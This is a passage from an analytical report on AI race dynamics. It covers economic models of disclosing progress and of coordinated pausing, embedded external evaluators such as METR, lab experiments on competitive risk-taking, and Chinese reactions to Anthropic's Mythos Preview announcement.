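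### Revealing progress to discourage a rival

Everything so far assumes that the rival could still catch up. If the lead were too large, news of it would make speeding up less attractive to the rival, and advanced developers would publish more readily than others. Ding notes this when comparing the model with two 2026 working papers. Kocourek and Kováč study when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing its research. Shao and colleagues study milestones that prove an idea feasible but also show a wider lead. They find that firms disclose these milestones when the discouraging effect is stronger.

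The earlier paper *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) explains how this works, using a model in which two firms each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. A firm that works harder is likely to make a breakthrough sooner, but its costs rise with the square of its effort. It can prove that it has made its first breakthrough without revealing the method, as Samsung did when it published a video of its folding phone. A benchmark score in a system card can similarly show what a model can do without revealing how the developer achieved it.

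The effect on the rival depends on where the rival stands. Kocourek measures the difficulty of research by combining its cost, the firms' impatience and the value of the patent. Solving the equations for a difficulty of 0.2, when both firms know each other's position, gives these responses:

- A rival with no breakthrough cuts its effort by about 29% when the other firm makes one.
- A rival that has already made its first breakthrough works about 36% harder when the other firm draws level.

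Whether a firm should reveal its own breakthrough depends on how soon its rival is likely to have one. If research is hard (a difficulty above about 0.17), the rival will probably stay behind for a long time, so the firm reveals its breakthrough at once. If research is easy (below about 0.11), the rival will soon catch up and then work harder because it knows the race is close, so the firm keeps quiet. Between these values, each firm would like the other to reveal first, and they reveal at random. Once one firm has revealed a breakthrough, the other never reveals its own.

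Competition at the AI frontier looks more like the case where catching up is easy, since the best open-weight model is only about three months behind. A developer is unlikely to discourage a competitor that will match its results within months. It might discourage one that lacks the chips to follow, although that competitor could still copy the developer's outputs or wait for prices to fall.

Kocourek also finds that firms do better when they can choose whether to reveal than when they must reveal everything or can reveal nothing. This finding doesn't transfer to safety policy, because it concerns only the firms' profits and the model's patent race doesn't include accidents.

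A rival may also respond by changing the kind of work it does. In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025), firms choose between building a product with existing technology and researching a better technology first. Under some conditions, a firm that learns its competitor has found the better technology abandons its own research and rushes out a product with the old one, because it expects the competitor to finish soon. The AI equivalent would be a company rushing a release with its existing methods. Its total spending might not change, so an observer looking for a bigger training budget could miss the shift.

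In the same model, very large rewards for winning can make firms hide their discoveries if the law also strongly protects firms that discover a technology first but don't patent it. Developers who expect advanced AI to be worth trillions have a similar reason for secrecy.

Evidence from other industries is mixed on whether competition encourages disclosure. *Deterrent Disclosure* (Glaeser and Landsman, 2019) found that patent applicants in more competitive industries chose to disclose their patents earlier, which is consistent with trying to deter competitors. *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* (Kao, 2025) found that the approval of a competitor's drug made a firm 13% less likely to report its own clinical trial results.

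The two findings are compatible because a patent applicant has some legal protection for what it discloses, whereas a company gains none by reporting trial results. Kao's result also fits Kocourek's prediction that a firm stops revealing its progress once its rival has succeeded. Nobody can patent a level of capability, so AI developers have less protection than patent applicants and, on this evidence, are more likely to behave like the drug companies.

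### Whether the rival believes the warning

In Ding's model, the rival never doubts the danger. In practice, a competitor may suspect that the developer issuing the warning is exaggerating, either to slow others down or to advertise. OpenAI's chief executive, for example, called the presentation of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing".

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes two developers that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Because they fear losing their position, both set too high a risk threshold for acting, and they fail to act jointly even when the warnings are compelling. A developer that shares evidence selectively to make the danger look worse also undermines trust in any evidence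 it shares.

In the model, a warning is most credible to a rival that can almost verify the evidence for itself. Such a rival is also likely to be close enough to catch up, while a distant rival has less reason to speed up or to believe the warning. The developer whose restraint matters most may therefore be the one that understands the danger best and has the strongest motive to race. However, a rival that can almost verify the danger probably has a similar AI model already, so it would learn little from the warning about the publishing developer's progress.

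Believing in the danger may not be enough to make developers slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines "warning shots", which are limited but frightening disasters. In its model of a winner-takes-all race, a warning shot barely reduces the pressure to deploy first, and it increases that pressure when developers hold some beliefs about themselves and their rival. It helps only if it is severe enough to make players and regulators change the rewards, for example by imposing liability or making winners share their profits. A published test result is unlikely to slow a race that an actual disaster wouldn't slow.

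Ding's conclusions depend on the assumption that confirming the danger raises the rival's cost of rushing. If it did not, and everything else in the example stayed the same, the rival would need to be only 30% sure that the author was advanced before pursuing. At a return of 4, every warning would then trigger pursuit, and accident risk would rise by 0.027 percentage points instead of falling by 0.024.

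The winner-takes-all assumption is probably too strong for AI companies, since several of them earn large revenues at once. But a rival could ignore the danger for other reasons, such as trusting its own safeguards or expecting most of the harm to fall on other people.

### Confidential reporting in practice

*Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities*, a 2024 proposal by O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is the closest real counterpart to Ding's private channel. It proposes institutions to which developers would report dangerous capabilities in confidence. Anthropic used a narrower version of the idea with Mythos Preview when it sent details of unpatched flaws to the people who could fix them. This kept the flaws from attackers, but Anthropic announced the model publicly at the same time, so competitors still learned of its progress.

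Private reports can also be compulsory, like the summaries of internal risks that California requires. Ding recommends that an oversight body or outside evaluator hold confidential records of all evaluations, so that somebody can compare what developers publish with what they withhold. A regulator that only stores these records prevents no accidents, because the benefit in the model comes from defenders who act on the report.

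Since October 2026, outside assessors have also worked inside the leading companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it was giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools. METR had less access for its earlier reviews of individual risk reports.

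Anthropic said that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Independent assessors see this material and publish their reasoned conclusions. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto those conclusions, but EconoTimes notes that it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

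OpenAI loosened its terms for outside assessors between June and November. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

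Delaying a warning may do more than redacting it to keep rivals from racing to catch up. A rival has less reason to rush if it learns that a developer was ahead three months ago than if it learns that the developer is ahead now, especially if the model has since gone on sale. The conclusion of a redacted report, such as METR's October assessment of Anthropic, can still alarm a rival.

Assessors may make a developer's position clearer than the developer would. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing its research speed-up as roughly twofold rather than less than twofold. This correction helps the public, but it also lets a competitor learn that Anthropic is moving faster than the original wording implied.

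For such a report to encourage restraint, rivals must trust the assessor. In September, before the team moved in, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacked the staff and independence for the job and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them.

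Those ties don't show that METR's findings are wrong, and METR has published some conclusions in stronger terms than Anthropic had used. But a competitor, particularly one in another country, might see METR as being on Anthropic's side. It could then dismiss the report's warnings as exaggerated and still believe its findings about Anthropic's progress.

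## Models in which rivals watch for each other's restraint

A developer can reveal how capable its AI systems are or what it is doing, such as whether it has slowed or stopped work on more capable ones. Most of the models so far concern capability. But a test score shows only what a developer has already built, and a rival that would slow down if others did needs to know what they are doing.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but said a deal to pause would be very hard to enforce. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why it is so hard for rivals to stop together.

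### When each firm can see the other stop

In one model, two firms develop a technology at the same steady speed until each decides to stop. A firm that stops keeps earning money from what it has built, but it can never resume. Its profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. While either firm continues, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends only on the more advanced of the two firms' technologies and disappears once both firms have stopped.

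Each firm weighs the percentage gain in future profits from further development against the chance of losing them all. If another year's work would double its future profits, the firm continues until a year's work carries a 50% chance of disaster. Firms in the model take such large risks because they ignore the harm to everyone else.

If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, the race always ends between two points, unless a disaster ends it sooner. The earlier point is where a monopolist would stop, and the later is where a firm would stop if it believed its rival's technology would advance no further. Further development looks most profitable under that belief, so a firm that wants to stop even then has no reason to continue. It also knows that its rival will see it stop and then want to stop too.

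In one of the paper's examples, firms compete for shares of a growing market while the danger rises over time. If the unit of time is a year, the monopolist stops after about 1.9 years, when the chance that a disaster has happened is 44%. The later point comes at about 3.5 years, when that chance is 78%. The firms avoid an endless race because they can see each other perfectly, but in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh plot for these numbers, both continue to the later point.

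### When news of a stop is slow

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. The firm that stopped loses ground during the delay, and the danger continues because its rival is still working.

If firms take long enough, on average, to learn that a rival has stopped, racing forever can be an equilibrium. Neither firm gains by stopping alone, so both continue until a disaster occurs. This is the worst equilibrium, and there may be others in which the firms stop. If the average delay is short enough, the firms stop in every equilibrium, under some mild conditions on profits and risk. But each firm would like the other to stop first, because it can get slightly ahead before it learns of the stop. Both therefore hold out and overshoot the later stopping point. The expected overshoot is of the same order as the average delay, so it shrinks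 to zero as the delay does.

Another of their examples gives an idea of how much delay the firms can tolerate. Again taking the unit of time as a year, a year's development raises a firm's own profits by 65%, cuts its rival's by 22% and carries a 63% chance of disaster. For each dollar of current annual profit, a firm can expect a total of:

- $10 if both firms stop now
- $1.18 if both race forever
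- $0.74 if it stops and its rival never does.

A firm that stops first therefore risks 44 cents for a possible gain of $8.82. In this example, the risk is worth taking unless news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. No plausible delay in AI is that long, so delay alone wouldn't keep these two firms racing.

The $10 depends on a firm keeping its profits after it stops. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a winner-takes-all race in which firms sometimes deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money by it. Such a firm has little to gain from stopping when a rival does, however quickly it learns that the rival has stopped.

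### When a rival may never stop

The prospects are worse if each firm suspects that the other would never stop. Trust here means the probability a firm gives to its rival being willing to stop. Two willing firms can end the race if one stops first and hopes that the other follows, or if both stop on an agreed date.

Stopping first is worthwhile if

odds that the rival is willing ≥ loss from stopping alone / gain from being followed after the delay.

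Stopping on the agreed date is worthwhile if

odds that the rival is willing ≥ loss from stopping alone / cost of waiting to check that the rival has stopped.

In the main case, the agreed date requires less trust, which gives three levels:

- With low trust, both firms race forever in every equilibrium, even if both would have been willing to stop.
- With medium trust, stopping on an agreed date is an equilibrium, but so is racing forever, because neither firm will go first.
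- With high trust, going first becomes worthwhile, so racing forever is no longer an equilibrium for willing firms. They may still hold out for too long, but the chance that they never stop falls quickly as trust rises.

When rivals find out sooner that one of them has stopped, the first to stop gains more from being followed, so stopping first is easier. But an agreed stopping date is harder to keep, because each rival loses less by waiting to check that the others have stopped.

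Suppose two companies promise to stop on 1 January, and each suspects that the other is bluffing. If it would take years to find out, a company that waits to check risks a disaster throughout those years, so it may as well stop on the day. If inspectors report every few months, waiting adds much less risk of disaster and protects the company from being the only one to stop. Both companies then wait, and the inspectors find that neither has stopped. If inspectors report every day, stopping first may be worth the risk, because a willing rival will follow almost at once.

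With the same profits and danger as before and trust of 8%, the agreed date works if news takes more than about 2.3 years on average. If news takes between seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is an endless race. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first is worthwhile. Better monitoring therefore makes things worse until it cuts the average delay below seven months.

With these numbers, faster news can backfire only if trust is between about 7% and 12%. This range depends heavily on the yearly chance of disaster. If that chance is 45% instead of 63%, the formulas give a range of about 34% to 42%, because waiting to check is less risky.

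Faster news helps only if both firms are willing to stop. If a trust level of 8% is accurate, both are willing less than 1% of the time, and if either refuses, disaster follows however fast the news travels. Faster news is most useful to two willing firms that underestimate each other, but more trust may help them more. With a delay of just under seven months, trust of 8% provides almost no guarantee that two willing firms will ever stop, while at 50% the chance that they race forever is below 1%.

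### Pauses that a firm can undo

Most real pauses are easier to reverse than the permanent stop in *Racing to Ruin*. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, firms can change speed whenever they like. Safety research advances steadily, and a disaster is possible only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of that research. Firms that pace themselves advance no faster than the research does.

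When the firms can see each other's progress and the risk is low, they can't sustain pacing. At intermediate risk, they can sustain either pacing or racing, and a firm can't escape a race by slowing down alone. In one example, a leader that slows until its rival catches up and then resumes racing gets 0.340 per unit of current profit, compared with 0.345 if it never slows. At high risk, racing no matter what happens is no longer an equilibrium.

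The paper then assumes that each firm's internal progress stays hidden until deployment, so a firm can cheat for a while and build a lead before its rival notices. With the profit figures from that example and a constant risk of 0.9 whenever technology is ahead of safety, pacing is worth 0.400. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices immediately and 0.417 if it never does. Firms keep pacing if the rival would notice cheating within 0.61 units of time. The units are arbitrary, so this figure is not an estimate for AI, but it illustrates how a hidden lead can make a promise to slow down worthless. At high risk, firms can keep pacing however long the delay, because even undetected cheating isn't worth the danger.

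Capability reports can reveal a firm's conduct in this model. A firm's capability is the sum of its past work, so two reports from different dates show how fast it moved between them. The reports have to cover internal models, because a firm can speed up without changing its public model. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example through evaluators like METR who work inside the company. This would make restraint possible but would not guarantee it, because racing remains an equilibrium whatever the delay.

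A shorter delay never makes pacing harder in the second model, but it can undo an agreed stop in the first. Firms in the second model do not doubt each other's willingness and can speed up again if a rival cheats. Neither paper combines distrust with a pause that a firm can reverse. A firm that could resume would lose less by pausing first, so moderately fast news would probably do less harm than in *Racing to Ruin*.

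### More firms and disagreement about the danger

Both papers mainly study two firms. The later stopping point in *Racing to Ruin* still holds for more than two firms if they can see each other immediately, but Fudenberg and Koh work out the effects of delay and distrust only for two. Distrust probably matters more in a larger group, because the danger continues if even one firm refuses to stop. If each of five firms is independently 90% likely to be willing to stop, the chance that all five are willing is only 59%.

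The firms also know exactly how dangerous the technology is at each stage. Real developers disagree about this, and a developer that thinks the danger is small may behave like one that would never stop. In the example where a year's work raises profits by 65%, a perfectly rational firm keeps going if it thinks the yearly chance of disaster is below about 39%.

Safety publications may therefore also influence whether rivals stop. A rival persuaded by published evidence of the danger may become willing to stop. If rivals believe a developer's published worries, they also have some reason to think that the developer would stop too. Neither paper models this kind of persuasion.

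### Which publications show conduct

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that news that a rival has stopped is always true, even if it comes late. In practice, a developer can prove that it has a capability much more easily than it can prove that it has stopped. It can let outsiders test its model, but no test of that model can show that the developer isn't training a better one.

Most capability evaluations reveal little about a developer's restraint. For example, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's tests of how well public models perform on skills relevant to AI research. A rival can learn from these tests how good those models are, but not whether their developers have since slowed down.

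A withheld release reveals something a developer has done. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale, but its staff went on using it. Whether this counts as restraint depends on whether the danger comes from development or deployment. In *Racing to Ruin*, developing the technology is dangerous, so withholding a finished model does not reduce the risk. In the version of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* with hidden progress, only deployed models are dangerous, so withholding one would reduce the risk.

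Promises are weaker evidence of restraint. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for developers to improve their models more slowly. Rivals can infer from it what Amodei wants, and perhaps that Anthropic would join a coordinated slowdown, but not that Anthropic has slowed down. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, includes a section on steps the company has taken voluntarily. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the follow-up's five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Rivals would need someone inside the company to confirm that it was obeying such a limit.

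Anthropic says it would expect its published figures on AI-led research, oversight and computing power to shift if developers coordinated on pacing. To see a change, a rival would need a later set of figures to compare with the first. Even then, the figures for AI-led research and computing power are shares, which could stay the same while the total amount of research grew.

A developer can also promise to keep a capability measure within a limit, so that each new figure shows whether it has kept its promise. Under OpenAI's proposal for pretraining loss, as Kaplan describes it, each developer would commit not to cross a given limit until it had reached a milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI. But a developer could stay within a loss limit and still improve its models quickly through later training, unless the limits also covered other measures.

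METR's October assessment of Anthropic comes closest to the kind of news that rivals in these models would need. METR began the work in August and published on 5 November, so a slowdown in that period could have become public within about three months. Although the assessment was redacted, METR was allowed to say whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. But it found that Anthropic had sped up, which would give a rival waiting for signs of restraint a reason to keep racing.

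## Laboratory experiments on behaviour in races

The race models assume that rivals work out their best response and carry it out. Experimenters can check what people do by having them race each other for money. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and asked each to play a company competing for technological supremacy.

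In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe development 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later one. The player who had moved further won 100 units (worth £2), and tied players got 50 each.

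At the end of the race, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback. Tied players ran the same risk, but losers ran none.

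### The predictions that failed

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's choice in a separate gambling task to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time on average in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group.

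The researchers added the 10% group later, and its average was 64.0%. Its difference from each of the other groups is barely statistically significant and may partly reflect differences in who took part. The groups played on different dates, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that control for nationality, the maximum risk has no significant effect.

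### Following a rival's Unsafe choice

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Exploratory findings need more caution than registered ones, because anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance.

The clearest pattern was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. The regressions estimate how each factor changes the odds of choosing Unsafe (the chance of Unsafe divided by the chance of Safe). In one of the simpler versions, the coefficient for a rival's previous Unsafe choice is 0.863, which multiplies the odds by e^0.863, or about 2.4. This would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 70%. In the fullest version, the coefficient is 0.607 for a player who has just chosen Safe, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%.

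The preregistered analysis gives a weaker result. It allows each pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe choices, so it attributes some of the similarity between two players to the pair rather than to the rival's last move. The coefficient falls to 0.282 and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057).

### Being ahead or behind

The evidence that falling behind makes people choose Unsafe is shakier than the paper's title implies. In the fullest regression, the effect of a player's position depends on what both players did in the previous round. Adding up its terms gives these figures:

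| Previous round | Coefficient for each step ahead | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.296 | × 0.74 |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −0.078 | × 0.92 |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +0.170 | × 1.19 |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.205 | × 1.23 |

After both players had chosen Safe, a player who would be 50% likely to choose Unsafe when level would be about 57% likely when one step behind and 43% likely when one step ahead. The paper gives a significance test for only this one of the four effects, and the result is barely significant (p = 0.048). After a player's own Unsafe choice, being ahead was instead associated with more Unsafe choices. The simpler regressions, which estimate one effect of being ahead for all situations, also give a small positive estimate, but it isn't significant at the 5% level. One possible reason for the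 positive association is that people who habitually choose Unsafe get ahead by doing so.

The rules also gave losing players a reason to choose Unsafe besides catching up. Losers couldn't suffer a setback, whereas a real developer that cuts corners while trailing can still cause an accident. A player who was sure to lose could therefore collect the extra 1.4 units each round at no risk. With a maximum risk of 90%, losing on purpose could even raise a player's expected earnings. Against a rival who always chose Unsafe, a player who chose Safe once and Unsafe from then on would finish half a step behind and earn an expected 16.6 units, compared with 6.8 for choosing Unsafe from the start.

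Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which players tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Always choosing Unsafe did best at a maximum risk of 10%. At 60%, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move, and at 90% it was to start with Safe and then copy. Always choosing Safe did badly at every risk level, because a rival could choose Unsafe once, choose Safe from then on, and win by half a step. In this game, players keep choosing Safe only if they can see what their rivals do. The version that best fitted the real participants included a lot of random behaviour.

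### What the experiment implies for safety papers

If companies behaved like these participants, a company that learned from a rival's paper that it was behind might take more risks. Learning that the rival was taking care might have the opposite effect, and the evidence for this second effect is somewhat stronger. A single document can convey both kinds of information. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview disclosed that the company had a much stronger model and that it had held the model back from general release.

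The experiment can't establish either effect. Every participant saw the rival's position and last choice, so there was no uninformed group for comparison. The researchers also didn't assign the rivals' choices, so a player's earlier moves could have influenced both what the rival did and what the player did next. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting their coefficients as causal effects.

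A setback also harmed only the player who suffered it, so the experiment can't show whether people would hold back to avoid a disaster that hurt everyone. The participants were individuals with two minutes to make each decision and a few pounds at stake, whereas a company has more time, more advisers and far more to lose.

### Hiding or revealing a rival's score

Other experimenters have varied what competitors know about each other. They mostly measured effort, so their results bear on pursuit more than on safety.

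In *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022) had 96 students compete in pairs in ten-period contests. In each period, a student could pay $1 to draw an innovation of random quality, and the best innovation at the end of the contest won $10. Every student played eight contests seeing only their own results and eight with a leaderboard that also showed the best score so far.

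The leaderboard reduced effort. Pairs paid for an average of 8.50 draws without it and 7.54 with it. In a second experiment, with 172 students in groups of four and a $30 prize, the averages were 18.83 without the leaderboard and 14.93 with it. Students who knew they were leading cut back much more than those who knew they were behind. In the last period of the two-player contests, when the best score was 15 or less, leaders paid for another draw 20% of the time and followers 63%. When the best score was above 15, leaders did so 6% of the time and followers 39%.

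Bossard, Möller and Roux (2026), in *Procuring New Ideas*, found an effect in the other direction. They randomly assigned 324 students to learn their rival's exact score, only who was ahead, or nothing about the rival's result. Each student paid 1 point to draw a number from 1 to 10, then decided whether to pay 10 points for a second draw. The student with the higher best draw won a prize of 20, 40 or 100 points.

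When the prize was 20, students who knew the exact score were about 7 percentage points more likely to pay for the second draw than those who knew only who was ahead. At the larger prizes, the difference wasn't statistically significant. Learning who was ahead didn't significantly change total investment compared with learning nothing, perhaps because it encouraged followers and discouraged leaders.

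In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2020) studied real online prediction contests and ran competitions among students. According to Bossard and colleagues, Lemus and Marshall estimated that the contest platform Kaggle would receive 21% fewer submissions without its leaderboard.

Bossard and colleagues explain the conflicting results by the size of the prize relative to the cost of competing. In their model, people already have plenty of reason to invest when the prize is large, so news about a rival mostly discourages them. When the prize is small, learning that the rival is beatable can persuade some people to invest when they otherwise wouldn't. Hudja and colleagues point to the length of the contest, and calculate that a leaderboard would increase effort if their contest had enough periods.

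It isn't obvious which case AI resembles. Developers expect enormous prizes, but their costs are enormous too. The race has no fixed end date, so it is more like a long contest, where a leaderboard should increase effort.

In both sets of experiments, everyone knew that a better result was possible, but a developer may not know this. Hudja and colleagues describe an experiment by Deck and Kimbrough (2017) in which competitors weren't sure that the innovation they sought existed. Hearing that nobody had found it made them more pessimistic, and hiding this news led to more innovation. A safety paper that reports a new capability shows that it is achievable, so by the same reasoning it should encourage rivals who had doubted this.

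### Close and distant rivals

In the one-off race models, rivals are tempted to cut safety when the gap between them is narrow, while a distant follower accepts defeat. The experiments support a similar claim, that close rivals make more effort. Bossard and colleagues found that when students knew the exact scores, both leaders and followers were more likely to pay for a second draw if the gap was small. For a given leading score, each extra point between the two players reduced a follower's odds of paying by about 11% and a leader's by about 8%.

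This surprised the researchers, because the gap shouldn't have mattered. A follower who has drawn a 7 and one who has drawn a 2 have the same chance of beating an 8 with a new draw. The students apparently tried harder just because the contest felt close. If developers share this tendency, news of a narrow lead could speed up a race more than the models predict.

Experiments on patent races, in which players build up progress over many rounds, also find strong competition between level rivals. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, players always knew each other's position. They made the most effort when tied, and leaders made more effort than followers. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002), an earlier experiment, found less support for the theory. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close, and a widening gap did not turn the race into a near-monopoly.

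Followers may be slower to give up than the models assume. In the last period of the leaderboard contests, Hudja and colleagues predicted that followers facing a score above 15 would pay for another draw 21% of the time, but the followers did so 39% of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han's regressions can't settle the matter, because they assume that each extra step has the same effect on the odds, which would hide a pattern in which close followers gamble and distant ones give up.

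None of these experiments tests whether close rivals become less safe when they learn how close they are. Participants could choose how safe to be in only one race, where every position was visible, and not in the contests with hidden scores.

### Learning one's rank and taking risks

Experiments on investing come closer to testing whether learning that one is behind leads to risk-taking, because the researchers controlled who saw a ranking. *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) studied 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Professionals who were doing badly took more risk when they could see their rank, even though the ranking was anonymous and carried no reward. Students reacted only when their pay depended on how they did against others.

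Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues (2021), in *Social Motives and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions*, used some of the same data and added groups of six who knew that the researchers would publicly name the winner or the loser. In these groups, students who were behind took more risk too, close to the professionals' level. Public naming did not raise the professionals' average risk-taking, apparently because those who were behind already took more risk when they saw a private ranking.

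The investors risked only their own returns and could not tell from their rank how easy it would be to catch up. Still, the results suggest that experiments with students and online volunteers may understate how strongly competitive professionals react to being behind.

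## How rivals reacted to disclosures by AI developers

In 2026 Anthropic announced a model it would not sell, and Chinese analysts, American competitors and both countries' governments responded publicly. The stakes were far higher than in a student contest, but everyone heard the news at about the same time, so there is no uninformed group for comparison. Several of the most vocal respondents also had a commercial interest in the matter.

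### The announcement and who got access

About two weeks before Anthropic announced the model, a mistake in its publishing system exposed a draft blog post about the model, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. China Electronics News (2026), a trade newspaper, reported that the draft described very strong hacking abilities and unprecedented risks. A rival could therefore have begun to react in March.

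Anthropic officially announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists some of the company's claims. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of flaws across every major operating system and browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, and had turned flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks. According to CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point*, Anthropic also described engineers with no security training who gave the model a task overnight and found a working attack in the morning.

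Anthropic said some of these hacking abilities emerged from general improvements to the model, without deliberate training. A rival can therefore expect similar abilities to appear as its own general models improve.

Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, access to the model through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. About two months later it added some 150 more, in over 15 countries, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *尖矛厚盾，偏偏不卖* (2026). Anthropic left out Chinese security companies. They learned on the same day what the model could do and that they couldn't use it, so it is hard to tell which they were reacting to.

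### What Chinese readers concluded

*Claude Mythos*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, translated several early reactions. Few Chinese observers openly doubted what Anthropic said about the model, and some were sympathetic. A writer for the tech outlet GeekPark defended Anthropic's decision to describe the danger while withholding the model, arguing that defenders only act on threats they know about.

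Founder Park, a sister publication for entrepreneurs, was gloomier, and took the announcement as a sign that followers might fall further behind and know less about the size of the gap. It had assumed that the leading companies would always sell their best models. If they stopped, in its view, Chinese developers could no longer train their own models on the best models' answers, and would find it harder to learn how those models solved problems. It also expected American companies to become more secretive.

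Anthropic planned to charge partners $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output once they had used up their free credits. Another commentator, Cyber Zen Heart, thought this new price band revealed more than any single test score, because it showed that Anthropic believed its lead was big enough to charge for. It said Anthropic wouldn't let you use the model but was "telling you exactly how strong that model is".

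Security specialists worried more about attacks than about the race. A researcher using the pseudonym Wen'an told the outlet X.PIN that Mythos Preview mainly made hacking easier for people with little skill, and thought it made sense to let large companies prepare first. Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC objected to the choice of companies. Much of China's critical infrastructure runs on open-source software in which the model had found serious flaws. Glasswing partners would hear about the flaws and the fixes early, while Chinese companies would have to look for them on their own.

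The longest response is an essay by an unnamed veteran of the Chinese security industry, written after reading Anthropic's safety report on the model. Clark (2026), in *China is terrified of Anthropic's Mythos*, posted a machine translation to a mailing list on 12 May. The essay compares China to an army sharpening swords while its enemy brings out a Gatling gun. Its author points out that the domestic software China has adopted to replace foreign products still contains a lot of open-source code from around the world, so a model that searches that code for flaws is also searching software used by Chinese power grids and banks. The author also understood from the report that the model could turn a published fix into a working attack in less than a day, and warned that many Chinese organisations install fixes once a month.

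The essay's three main recommendations are that China plant decoy systems to expose intruders, use AI to spot unusual behaviour on its networks, and train its own cybersecurity model to match or surpass Mythos. The first two are defensive measures that a safety warning is supposed to prompt, while the third is an attempt to catch up. Defenders and rivals are separate players in Ding's model, but the essay's recommendations fit both roles.

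The essay asks for a specialised security model. China Electronics News described Mythos as one on 17 April, when it said the model brought both pressure and opportunity for the domestic industry, but Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. A company that mistook it for a specialised tool might invest in a security product instead of a bigger general model. If many did, the announcement sped up Chinese work on cyber defence and offence more than the race to build more capable general models.

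### Products presented as China's answer

Chinese security companies quickly worked Mythos into their sales material. In May, NSFOCUS opened its *Security Plan for AI Threats* (2026) with an overview of the model's abilities. OODA Loop's *China’s cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns* reports that in a June speech Zhou Hongyi, founder of 360 Security Technology, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said China had to develop an equivalent. Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a “Chinese Mythos”* (2026) adds that he used the same speech to promote his company's system.

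OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment* treats 360's AI security system, Tulongfeng, as Beijing's response to Mythos, which attributes a company's product to the Chinese government. Whether Tulongfeng was a response at all depends on when 360 started work on it, which its launch date doesn't show. A company that had been building such a system for two years would still have had good reason to call it an answer to Mythos once Mythos was in the news.

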